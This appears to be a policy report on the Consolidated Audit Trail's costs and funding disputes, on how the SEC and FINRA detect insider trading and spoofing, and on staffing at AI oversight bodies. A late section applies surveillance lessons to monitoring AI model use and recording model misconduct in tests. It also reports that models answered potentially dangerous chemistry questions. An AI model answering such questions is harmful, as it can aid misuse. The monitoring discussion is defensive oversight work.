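The latest budget is about $101 million below the first one for 2025, even though data volume has risen. The SEC and the SROs achieved this by reducing what the system has to do. In December 2024 the SEC agreed to simpler processing for options market makers' quotes and cheaper storage for old raw files. In September 2025 it excused the SROs from further requirements, including one to link the public record of prices and trades to the order data. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that decision two months after a court struck down the way the industry paid for the CAT. The end of personal data collection, which the SEC made permanent in January 2026, also saved money.

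The largest single package of changes came next, in December 2025, when CAT LLC, the company through which the SROs own the database, proposed changes that it expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten. The SEC approved them with modifications on 27 March 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

The dates suggest that this package explains little of the fall so far. The SROs approved a 2026 budget of $156 million in early December 2025, before they filed the proposal. So about $92 million of the $101 million fall came before the proposal, unless they were already counting on approval. Because the changes were approved in late March, they save money for only part of 2026, and the 2027 budget should show more of their effect.

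### The fight over who pays

For years the SROs paid for the CAT themselves by lending CAT LLC money, and the loans reached $915 million. The SROs always intended to recover part of this from brokers, but they and the SEC did not settle on a method until 2023, and brokers paid their first fees in 2024.

The 2023 method split a small fee on every trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange (or FINRA, for trades away from the exchanges). But the SROs could pass their third on to their member brokers, so brokers could end up paying the entire fee while the SROs controlled the budget.

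Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, and the American Securities Association, a trade group for regional brokers, challenged the funding order in court. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for them. It found that the SEC had not justified letting the SROs pass on all of their costs, and had relied on its 2016 economic analysis although the CAT had since become far more expensive. The court set aside the order but delayed the ruling's effect so that the SEC could do a new analysis.

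The ruling did not strike down the CAT, but it left the SROs running a database without a secure way to charge for it and put pressure on the SEC to cut the cost. Atkins said at the time of the September cuts that the CAT had to become more efficient, "especially after the recent decision."

CAT LLC filed a revised funding model on 5 September 2025, and the SEC put an interim model in place by order on 16 March 2026 (SEC, 2026). Brokers on both sides of a trade still pay under the interim model. A Federal Register (2026) notice sets out their fee, which is meant to recover the CAT's budgeted costs from May through December 2026, and the SROs pay separate fees. The American Securities Association and others challenged the new order in the same appeals court on 24 March.

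Costs from earlier years are also in dispute. FINRA (2026) has proposed charging brokers a further fee for pre-2022 costs that an earlier round of bills left out. The plaintiffs in a separate Texas class action, *Davidson v. Atkins*, argue that the SEC had no authority to make the SROs build the CAT. In February 2026 the judge granted the SEC's request to keep that case on hold until mid-July.

The SROs thus had to find the money before arguing about repayment. If the SEC had settled a lawful fee before construction began, the SROs would not have built up $915 million in loans, and brokers would have had a reason to question the budget while it was still small.

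### The SEC's proposal to take control

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the arrangement by rescinding Rule 613, which requires the SROs to run the CAT jointly. A new rule, 17a-26, would require each SRO and broker to send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or to an organization it designates. The SEC would own the system and pay for it with money appropriated by Congress. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

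Firms would report much the same information as before. Under the proposed clock rules listed in Legis1, the limit would stay at 50 milliseconds for most clocks. It would stay at one second for clocks used only for manual orders and for allocations, the reports that divide a completed trade among accounts. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

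The change affects who makes decisions about the CAT. The SEC said the existing structure had made the CAT harder to administer (Umesh, 2026, *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight*). Atkins described the goal as a system "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs." If the SEC had to fund the CAT from its own budget, it would have to weigh an expensive requirement against everything else it wanted to buy, a choice it did not face in 2012 or 2016.

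The industry largely agrees. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers and investment banks, blamed the CAT's funding and governance for its "insular decision making" and cost overruns. It wanted the SEC to abolish the joint plan and request the money from Congress. Citadel, FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX also supported paying for the CAT through appropriations when the SEC asked for views in April. SIFMA then backed the November proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

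All of these organizations now pay for the CAT, so their support for congressional funding is not surprising. The change may save them less than they expect. The SEC recovers its regular appropriation through small charges on share sales, known as Section 31 fees, and adjusts the rate to match its budget. Adding the CAT to that budget would raise the fees unless Congress made an exception. Exchanges and FINRA would pay the higher fees and pass them to brokers, who usually pass them to customers. Trading would therefore still fund the CAT, although Congress would vote on the amount.

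The exchanges are also concerned that, under the proposal, they would depend on the SEC for the CAT data they use to police their own members. Nasdaq and Cboe asked for all SROs to have equal access. Equal access matters more if FINRA CAT stays on as the operator, as SIFMA suggested it could, because FINRA would then both use the data and own the company that runs the CAT.

The American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal, after years of opposing the CAT as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to government surveillance and foreign hackers. Its support is a little odd, since the proposal would put the database directly in the government's hands, but the removal of personal data probably made the plan easier to accept. Randall also mentions a recent lapse in the handling of sensitive data at the SEC, so moving the CAT there would not clearly make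 it safer.

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, recalled the flash crash in its June letter on the SEC's review and urged the agency not to dismantle the CAT further. The November proposal partly addresses this concern by keeping nearly all of the reporting. However, it does not restore what the SEC has already cut, and it would make what remains depend on an annual vote. The CAT's latest budget of $147 million is about 7% of the roughly $2.1 billion the SEC has received annually in recent years. If Congress approved the transfer but not the extra money, the SEC would have to choose between the CAT and its other work.

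The SEC also has to be able to run the system. In August Atkins said the agency would examine whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The agency has recently shed many staff and still needs outside help, so its most likely course is to keep FINRA CAT as a contractor. That would spare brokers another change of builder. But the SEC would then depend on a supplier that holds the archive and knows the software, as it already does with MIDAS, and it would need enough of its own engineers to judge whether FINRA CAT's prices and technical choices were reasonable.

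## How surveillance software turns trading records into cases

The Consolidated Audit Trail takes in hundreds of billions of events a day. Regulators use surveillance software to search these records for patterns that might be abuse and raise alerts for people to review. Because abuse is rare, most alerts are likely to be false even when the software is accurate, so much of the work is finding the few that deserve an investigation.

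### From record to investigation

The regulator first cleans the records and links those that belong together. Jon Kroeper, who was responsible for FINRA's market surveillance, told a conference that FINRA combines the orders, cancellations, quotes and trades it receives into a "cross-market data model" (ThinkAdvisor, 2019). Software that looked at one exchange at a time would miss a trader who placed misleading orders on one exchange and profited on another. Bad records also cause problems at every later stage. In *Keynote Remarks at the Mid-Atlantic Regional Conference*, Clayton (2019), then the SEC's chairman, said that staff had used a tool called ATLAS to check brokers' blue sheets and found more than 80 million erroneous reports from three firms.

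Next, the software tests the linked records against known patterns of abuse. Orders C and D in the MIDAS example could be spoofing if one trader placed both. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a trader places a large order on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and cancels the large order within a second. But the rule would also flag many market makers, whose programs constantly revise their quotes. Raising the minimum size of the large order would remove some of those alerts but miss spoofers who use smaller orders.

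Software can also rank alerts so that reviewers start with the most suspicious. WatersTechnology's *Finra to Expand Use of Machine Learning for Market Surveillance* reports that FINRA wanted machine learning, software that learns its criteria from examples, to handle the easier cases and free its staff for complex ones. Steve Randich, then FINRA's chief information officer, told the publication that FINRA was "training the machine to do what the humans do" when they first judge an alert.

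An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. The trader may have been reacting to news, for example, or offsetting a risk in another market. If FINRA's analysts cannot explain an alert away, Kroeper said, they go to the firm and investigate.

Trading records show what a person did, but a case of insider trading or spoofing usually depends on what they knew or intended. Investigators therefore need emails, phone records and interviews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) described trading data as a "springboard" for the SEC's subpoenas and testimony.

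### Starting from a security

The older method of investigation starts with one stock. A company announces a merger, the price jumps, and FINRA or an exchange checks who bought shares shortly beforehand. The law firm Brooks Pierce notes that the SEC traditionally got its insider trading cases from these organizations, or from whistleblowers and reports of suspicious activity.

Arnold & Porter's *The SEC's "Trader-Based" Approach to Insider Trading Enforcement* (2016) explains the drawbacks of investigating one stock at a time. SEC staff don't start until the news breaks, and they then look only at people who traded that stock. They often contact those people quickly to pin down their stories, which gives anyone else involved time to agree on an explanation.

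Software has made the matching much faster. SEC examiners have a tool called NEAT that compares a firm's trades with a database of mergers and other corporate events. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, described one case in which staff used it to examine 17 million transactions in 36 hours, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Chair White Emphasizes Technology Agenda for 2014*.

Manipulation can happen without any news, so FINRA also searches all securities for known patterns. By early 2019 it was searching for more than 172 patterns, covering over 308 specific scenarios. One scenario in the wash sales pattern was "painting the tape", in which people trade among themselves to make a stock look active. FINRA took in nearly 67 billion events a day in 2018, with a peak of 135 billion, and more than 200 billion a day by January 2022. It does this under contract for 26 self-regulatory organizations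 (SROs) that run 35 exchanges.

Fixed rules worked less well as volumes rose and traders changed their methods. In FINRA's podcast *Deep Learning* (2022), two of the people in charge described how FINRA had turned 11 of its rule-based patterns into eight deep-learning models. A deep-learning model is a large network of simple calculations, which software adjusts during training until its outputs match examples that people have labelled. C.K. Chow, who led FINRA's team of ten data scientists, compared the task to recognizing images. The team worked out how to chart trading so that an analyst could see why it looked manipulative, and reasoned that a model could learn to recognize the same thing.

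Chow said that a shortage of labelled examples limited the models. FINRA had plenty for some kinds of manipulation and few for others, so the data scientists had to search for more or construct them. The models were also harder to check than rule-based software, because an engineer can compare a written rule with the code that carries it out, but a trained model contains no such rule. The team had to start with older records because the early CAT data was too inconsistent. When the team moved the models to CAT data, their output changed and they had to be tuned again.

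FINRA's staff still review everything the models flag. They discuss the mistakes with the data scientists, who add or remove examples and retrain the models. Susan Tibbs, who ran the manipulation group, did not expect FINRA ever to automate this work. When an exchange sends in a new kind of suspicious trading, the team can now add it to the training examples instead of working out how to rewrite a rule. Tibbs and Chow called the new process more efficient, but neither said how many alerts it produced or how many were false, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the models are than the rules.

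### Starting from the traders

The SEC's Market Abuse Unit, an enforcement team created in 2010, developed a method that starts with traders instead of stocks. Someone who buys stocks just before eight different takeovers is probably not just lucky, and if three people bought the same eight stocks, they may have a common source. The staff look for such groups in the trading data, then try to work out who could have given all of them the information. Arnold & Porter notes that the staff often do this covertly, contacting the traders only shortly before the SEC files a case, if at all.

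The unit's main tool is ARTEMIS, the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System. Daniel Hawke, a former chief of the unit, described it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019). ARTEMIS combines about 10 billion records of stock and options trades and ranks trades on measures that the SEC does not disclose. Staff can use it to find new suspects or people whom an existing investigation has missed. It also draws on information about account holders, according to Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2018).

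Hawke cites the case of Fei Yan, whom the SEC charged with trading ahead of two deals that his wife's law firm was working on. Yan had searched the internet for how the SEC detects unusual trades and used an account in another name. But SEC staff noticed profitable trades in deals that the same law firm had advised on, and traced them to him.

ARTEMIS had significant gaps in its data. Fortune (2016) reported that the SEC had no direct feed of trades and relied on blue sheets it had gathered in investigations. Someone who had traded only stocks that nobody had investigated would probably not appear in them. Blue sheets also leave out cancelled orders, so they are more useful for finding insider trading than spoofing. Even so, ARTEMIS let the SEC look for suspects without waiting for a referral from FINRA.

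Examiners in the SEC's Philadelphia office built ATLAS with the enforcement staff. It combines blue sheets with prices and public announcements. Clayton said that staff use it both to check the trading before a particular event and to search an entire list of trades for someone who repeatedly bought or sold ahead of news.

Similar trading is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software compares so many people. As an illustration, imagine a market of 1,000 stocks in which every trader buys 20 at random. The hypergeometric formula gives the chance that two traders have exactly k stocks in common:

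P(k) = C(20, k) × C(980, 20 − k) ÷ C(1000, 20)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The top of the fraction is the number of ways the second trader can pick k of the first trader's 20 stocks and the rest from the other 980. The bottom is the number of ways to pick any 20 stocks from 1,000. Adding the results for k = 5 and above gives a probability of about 2.4 in 100,000. If an investigator already suspected two particular people, an overlap of five or more stocks would be a striking coincidence. But 10,000 traders form about 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs would share that many by chance.

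| Stocks in common | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by luck among 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1 in 2,200 | 23,000 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 42,000 | 1,200 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 1.1 million | 46 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 38 million | 1 |

Raising the threshold to seven would remove almost all the pairs that match by chance, but it would also miss two people who shared a source and had acted on only five of its tips. Real traders also do not choose stocks at random. If all 10,000 picked their 20 stocks from the same 200 popular ones, about 3.5% of pairs, or 1.7 million, would share at least five.

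Investigators can reduce the number of matches by counting only profitable trades made shortly before news, since far fewer people share those by luck. They can then look for a connection outside the trading records, such as the law firm in Yan's case.

### How many alerts are right

Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have published how many surveillance alerts its software raises or what share of them are false. DATAVERSITY's *From Data to Insights* says FINRA sorts through more than 60,000 "triggering events" a year, but these are complaints, tips and disclosures that people send in.

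A second example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to abusers, and software flags 95% of those accounts and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 100 | 95 |
| Honest traders | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 |

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are correct, although the software wrongly flags only one honest account in 200. If each alert took half an hour, one analyst would need more than a year to review them all.

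Even if the software caught all 100 abusers, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, to about one in 10,500. A second check that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 90 abusers and 25 honest traders still flagged. But two patterns applied to the same trades tend to make the same mistakes, so a useful second check usually needs different evidence. Regulators therefore have good reason to have people review alerts and request other records before accusing anyone.

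False alarms also hurt the people they single out. Engstrom and Ho (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that defending oneself against a regulator is costly even for someone who is eventually cleared. Covert investigation spares some innocent traders that cost but also prevents them from correcting a mistake early.

Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies set aside a random set of cases for people to decide without the software, so that the agency and the public can compare the results. In surveillance, this would reveal false alarms better than missed abusers. In the example above, the software misses five abusers among about 995,000 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 of those accounts would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of them. A regulator could learn more about missed abusers by adding invented cases of manipulation to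 a copy of the data and counting how many the software finds.

Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Banker Snared by AI as U.S. Government Embraces New Tech* reports that the SEC would not explain how its algorithms had spotted insider trading by a former Goldman Sachs banker. In the same article, Engstrom warns that wealthy firms could work out how a tool operates and avoid it. That risk justifies hiding the measures and thresholds. But regulators could publish the percentage of alerts that led to an inquiry with little benefit to manipulators, and the public would learn a good deal about whether the software works.

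FINRA is stricter about the surveillance that brokers run on their own customers. Its 2026 oversight report criticized brokers for badly tuned alerts and for seldom looking across products or customers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* notes that the report also found too few people reviewing money-laundering alerts at some firms. Outsiders cannot tell whether FINRA's own surveillance has the same problems.

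### Regulators' own use of AI in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, wrote in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that it runs many algorithms that use AI to review hundreds of billions of market events a day. He said FINRA investigates what they find or refers it to the SEC or another agency. FINRA has also introduced generative AI for other work. About 40% of its employees use an internal chat tool each week for tasks such as summarizing documents and reviewing the risks at a firm. Cook expected the new tools to save many thousands of hours a year, with staff still checking the results.

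The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025, and one intended use of AI is detecting possible fraud. In a speech on 4 March 2026, summarized in Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), Atkins said that detection by an algorithm cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action." This rule is sensible because many alerts are likely to be false. But the SEC can still open an investigation because of an alert, and a false alarm starts to harm an innocent trader when it does.

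The SEC has given few details about AI in trade surveillance. The agency's official account of its AI program, *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025), says that staff use several large language models but does not mention trade surveillance. It adds that the SEC may withhold some uses of AI from its public list and may not have access to the code behind commercial products. ARTEMIS was apparently still in use in January 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* described its data as ideal for traditional machine learning.

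Few financial regulators elsewhere have made much use of generative AI. In a 2026 report for S&P Global, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues compare a survey of 148 supervisors around the world with surveys of the firms they oversee.

| Use of generative AI | Share of supervisors |
|---|---|
| Sustained deployment | 2% |
| Limited deployment | 16% |
| Pilot programs | 16% |
| Initial exploration | 30% |
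| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% |

Among financial institutions, 30% said they had fully deployed AI and another 43% said they used it in particular teams. But 54% of the supervisors said they lacked the ability to assess or oversee AI-based tools.

These figures are about generative AI, so they do not measure how many regulators use machine learning to search trading records. FINRA was using it for that purpose years before chat tools became common. A regulator could reasonably be slow to adopt a chatbot and still have good surveillance. The 54% is more worrying, since a supervisor that cannot assess an AI tool will struggle to judge a bank's tools or choose its own.

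### Monitoring AI systems at scale

An AI oversight body that searched records of how people use a model, or checked how a developer searches them, would face the same problem. Suppose a developer's software screens 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 100,000 false alerts a day. If each reviewer could handle 100 a day, the developer would need 1,000 reviewers for the false alerts alone. An oversight body should therefore ask what share of dangerous conversations the software catches, how many alerts are false, and how many alerts a person reads.

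The SEC's trader-based method might also help detect misuse of AI. Someone seeking help with a dangerous project could split it among several accounts so that each request looked harmless. To link those accounts, software would have to compare accounts with one another, and a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Many pairs would match for ordinary reasons, such as two students working on the same assignment.

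AI overseers would find it harder to copy how securities regulators decide whether an alert is right. FINRA's analysts may disagree about whether a trader meant to cancel an order when placing it, but they agree that this intent makes the order spoofing. People reviewing an AI model's conversation about a virus could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model should have answered, and software trained on their decisions would reproduce the inconsistency.

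The AI bodies also have few past cases for software to learn from. The SEC had been investigating insider trading for nearly 50 years when Arnold & Porter described its methods in 2016. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the SEC also uses software that applies lessons from past cases to decide which company filings deserve a closer look. Even a long record of cases is incomplete, because a fraud that nobody caught looks like honest business. As Best Practice AI's *The SEC's Division of Economic and Risk Analysis identifies potentially fraudulent activity* puts it, "outcomes are often unobservable." FINRA, with decades of cases, still had to construct examples of some kinds of manipulation.

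Examples of misconduct may be easier to produce for AI than for securities trading. A regulator cannot ask a trader to manipulate a copy of the stock market, but a testing institute can run a model thousands of times in a closed environment and record any misconduct. Software trained on those records might still miss misconduct that looks different in ordinary use. The institute would also have to recheck the software whenever a developer released a new model, much as FINRA had to retune its surveillance models when the trading data changed.

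## Hiring technical staff and placing them inside the agency

Surveillance software needs people who understand both trading and programming, and in 2010 the SEC had few of them. Over the next few years it hired economists, programmers and people from trading firms and spread them across several divisions. The CFTC relied more on visiting academics and lost most of them after an exchange complained about their access to data.

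### Whom the SEC hired

The best-documented hire is Gregg Berman, who worked on the flash crash analysis and then led the MIDAS project. NIRI, an association for investor relations staff, describes him as a physicist by training who co-managed hedge funds and then helped found RiskMetrics, a financial risk firm. According to Markets Media's *Gregg Berman, assoc. director of trading and markets at SEC, to leave* (2015), he joined the SEC's economics division in October 2009. He moved to the Division of Trading and Markets, which drafts the trading rules, a month after the crash. The SEC was lucky to have him already, because the investigation would probably have taken even longer if it had started looking for such a person in May 2010.

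Congress made it easier for the SEC to hire technical staff that July. Federal agencies normally have to advertise a post, rate the applicants and choose from the highest-rated group. The SEC already had a faster route for hiring accountants, economists and examiners, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, extended that route to people with specialized knowledge of market structure, surveillance or information technology. Even so, the SEC did not create an office for market data until 2012, and Berman took charge of it in January 2013, two years and eight months after the crash.

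Lawyers still outnumbered everyone else in the division Berman had joined. The SEC's *Brett W. Redfearn to Conclude Transformative Tenure* (2020) gives Trading and Markets 255 professional staff in December 2020, of whom 168 were attorneys. The technical staff made up only part of the remaining 87.

### Where the SEC placed them

Berman's Office of Analytics and Research was in the SEC's Trading and Markets division, alongside the people who wrote the rules. IR Impact's *SEC names flash crash specialist* reported that the office would also analyze new products and the rule changes that exchanges file with the SEC. In May 2014, as Flanagan reported, the office had several full-time MIDAS users and was studying trading in small companies and orders that sweep across several exchanges at once. Berman expected colleagues' requests to shape its later work. A lawyer drafting a rule on quotes could,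 for example, ask someone in the same division how long quotes usually lasted.

The SEC put other specialists among its investigators. The Analysis and Detection Center, whose staff use ARTEMIS, is part of the Market Abuse Unit. A quantitative team in the examinations program built NEAT, which examiners use to check trades.

The Division of Economic and Risk Analysis is instead a central pool of economists and data scientists who help the rest of the agency. Its staff directory, the SEC's *About the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*, listed 124 people when the agency last updated it on 2 November 2026.

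| Office in the division | People named | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation Economics | 34 | Evidence, damages and expert testimony for enforcement cases |
| Markets | 23 | Trading rules and market monitoring |
| Asset Management | 13 | Rules for funds and investment advisers |
| Corporate Finance | 12 | Rules for companies that issue securities |
| Financial Intermediaries | 11 | Rules for brokers, clearing agencies and rating agencies |
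| Risk Assessment | 11 | Risk models for examiners and investigators |
| Analytics and Super Intelligence Solutions | 10 | Data tools for any division |
| Chief Counsel and Managing Executive | 10 | Legal and administrative support |

The true total is higher, because the directory lists nobody in the offices for data standards and economic statistics. Most of the people it lists are financial economists. Only five have "data scientist" in their titles and one is an AI engineer, and all six work in the analytics office. Two economists are fellows and seven people are research associates, so the SEC does not rely only on experienced permanent staff.

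The division pools its economists but is not fully centralized. Most of its offices specialize in one kind of work, so an economist who studies brokers can do so for years. At least seven of the litigation economists work in regional offices such as Boston, Chicago and San Francisco, near the investigators they help. They still report to other economists, who are better able than a lawyer to notice a statistical mistake.

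The SEC's surveillance tools show both the benefit and the drawback of placing technical staff with the people who use their work. ARTEMIS, ATLAS and NEAT all came from people close to investigations or examinations, and each helped those people answer a question they had. But all three compare trading records with news or corporate events. A single team might have built much of that only once, though it might also have built a general system that suited nobody, or made examiners wait while it worked for investigators. The overlap was probably worth accepting to get something useful early.

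### The CFTC's visiting economists

The CFTC's Office of the Chief Economist conducts research and advises the agency on the costs and benefits of its rules. By 2014 the office had produced more than 100 papers on futures markets, according to the CFTC's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014). Each paper appeared as its author's own work, with a note that it did not state the agency's views. Besides permanent employees, the office used consultants and contractors, including academics who came to work with its data.

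The CFTC could offer these academics records that no university could buy and that identified the account behind each futures trade. In 2012 its chief economist, Andrei Kirilenko, and two academics, Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard, used such records to estimate how much high-frequency traders earned in the E-Mini.

The E-Mini trades on an exchange run by CME Group. In December 2012 CME complained to the CFTC that the agency was sharing sensitive market information with outside researchers, according to a letter obtained by Reuters under freedom of information law and described in GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program*. CME also questioned whether the agency had the authority to use confidential trading data for economic research. CME had a legitimate interest in protecting its customers' trading strategies, but it also had a commercial reason to dislike research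 into the profits of firms that traded heavily on its exchange.

CFTC managers looked into the complaint for two days, then shut down the research program and barred the economists from publishing or presenting any papers. In January 2013 the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, asked its inspector general, who works independently of management, to investigate. The final report came out on 21 February 2014.

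The CFTC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the law allowed economists to use confidential trading data for research. It found too little evidence to conclude that anyone had misused or improperly disclosed the data. But it could not clear the economists completely, because the CFTC lacked adequate controls on how people used the data or whether they took it away. The whole agency had this weakness, but managers had shut down only the economists' work.

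The inspector general also examined the paperwork that formally brought the economists onto the staff and found administrative errors. Such errors could have been serious, because a visitor needs a proper appointment to see records closed to outsiders, but the inspector general found that an agency can usually approve the work afterward. Managers had not checked whether other divisions had made the same mistakes.

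Publication resumed slowly. Of 24 papers awaiting approval, managers released three in October 2013, four more shortly before the final report and another five by the end of March 2014. Half were still waiting more than 15 months after the complaint. Some of the delayed papers contained no data derived from confidential records.

The inspector general acknowledged that careful review had a purpose. Suppose a paper gives the combined profit of two trading firms without naming them. Either firm could subtract its own profit and learn the other's. Someone has to check for problems like this before publication, but the check does not take eight months, least of all for a paper with no confidential data.

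CFTC managers strongly disagreed with the inspector general's approach to the facts and the law but promised faster reviews. Themis Trading read the report as suggesting that the CFTC may have broken a law requiring it to maintain the program. The inspector general was more cautious in summarizing the report, writing that the shutdown raised potential legal issues but that the law requires a program of research and information without specifically requiring economic research.

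The damage to staffing is clearer. Zwirb's *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress* quotes a 2015 follow-up in which the inspector general said the CFTC had eliminated two-thirds of the economists affiliated with the office. According to Law360's *CFTC Has Chronic Economist Shortfall, Watchdog Says*, a later inspector general report said the agency was chronically short of economists and that the shortage hindered critical research.

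The shutdown also came at a bad time. Congress had recently made the CFTC responsible for the $400 trillion market in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. Firms began reporting swap data on 1 January 2013, within weeks of the shutdown. The inspector general warned that so much complex data required knowledgeable staff as well as technology, but the agency was losing the people most experienced at analyzing large sets of trades.

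### What a regulator gives visitors in return

Visiting academics cost an agency little because their main reward is access to data and the right to publish. The inspector general called published research "the coin of the realm in academia." When the CFTC stopped publication, its visitors lost a benefit they had been promised, and future candidates had reason to doubt that they would be allowed to publish.

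The agency could have protected traders without doing this. It could have kept the records on its own computers, logged every search, let only summary results leave the building and set a deadline for reviewing papers. The log would also have protected the economists, because when CME complained, managers could have checked who had copied what and perhaps settled the matter in days. These measures would not remove the risk entirely, since visitors will remember what they saw and may later work for a competitor of the firms they studied.

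CME had limited power over the CFTC because the law obliged traders and exchanges to supply data whether or not they trusted the researchers. No law obliges developers to share information with the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, so a developer that suspected a visiting researcher of leaking details of an unreleased model could stop sharing. These bodies therefore need good records of who saw what even more than the CFTC did, and the records need to be in place before anyone complains.

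### Hiring at the AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest published technical staff of the bodies considered here. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The institute's website lists "over 100 technical staff", plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper may have counted only technical staff. The institute reached that size about two and a half years after its launch. The SEC took slightly longer than that to find a head for its analytics office.

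The AI Security Institute's employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Several describe the job as a government "tour of duty", a limited period of public service before or between other jobs. The institute lists an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a chief scientist and research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, was a 25-year-old American when The New York Times visited.

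The AI Security Institute says it built a structure that lets it work like a startup inside government. One sign of this is its job board, where at least four of eight undated listings invited "expressions of interest." These let a team find good candidates before it has a vacancy, which saves time when one opens.

CAISI, the US body, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISSI can expect little help from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A NIST official told CyberScoop in 2026 that the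 agency had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025.

CAISI can fill some technical posts using direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency appoint qualified people without the usual ranking of applicants. In a notice for its Frontier Assessment team, NIST justified this by citing a "severe shortage of candidates." Another vacancy, for someone to develop and improve AI evaluations, was open from 4 to 29 December 2025. Neither notice shows how long a successful applicant waited to start, and background checks can take longer than choosing the candidate.

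CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so engineers can join without leaving the city where many AI companies are based. But it requires US citizenship and generally expects people to work in person, according to its NIST careers page. The citizenship requirement is understandable for work with national security agencies, but it excludes many of the people who know most about advanced AI. An American leads the London red team, but a Briton without US citizenship could not apply for a similar job at CAISI.

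Less is public about the EU AI Office. When the European Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing AI systems that act with little supervision takes deep technical expertise, and that governments struggle to pay for it. Because the office enforces a law, it needs not only good model testers but also people who can explain a test result to a company's lawyers and defend it in court.

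Neither New York nor California appears to have published how many technical staff it has for its AI work. New York's office has little time to recruit before its law takes effect in January 2027. California's agencies can start reading incident reports with the staff they have, but they may have no one who can tell whether a developer's technical explanation makes sense.

### Borrowed expertise at the AI bodies

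CAISSI has also borrowed staff from industry. In February 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies data for AI models. The first result came on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The government chose the subject, and experts selected the questions. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them and found that even those that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

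The partnership gave a small agency access to chemists and test builders it could hardly have afforded. It also gave an outside company knowledge of a government test, whereas the CFTC's confidentiality problem was that it had shown outsiders private data belonging to the firms it regulated. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the questions had to stay private because models can learn tests that circulate widely. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen the questions, but CAISSI would be wise to keep some that Scale has never seen and compare models' results on the two sets.

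The British institute has similar ties. It recently expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, which removed the most obvious conflict. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the outside experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers. That rule protects the panel's credibility but excludes people with the most recent experience of building advanced models.

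### How close testers should be to decision-makers

At the SEC, the analysts in Trading and Markets worked in the same division as the people who wrote the rules. The British and US institutes write no rules, so their findings matter only if someone elsewhere in government uses them. For a time, Britain relied largely on one person, Jade Leung, to connect its institute to the rest of government. She was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs to become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts let her take a worrying result straight to the prime minister's office, but the arrangement depended on her staying.

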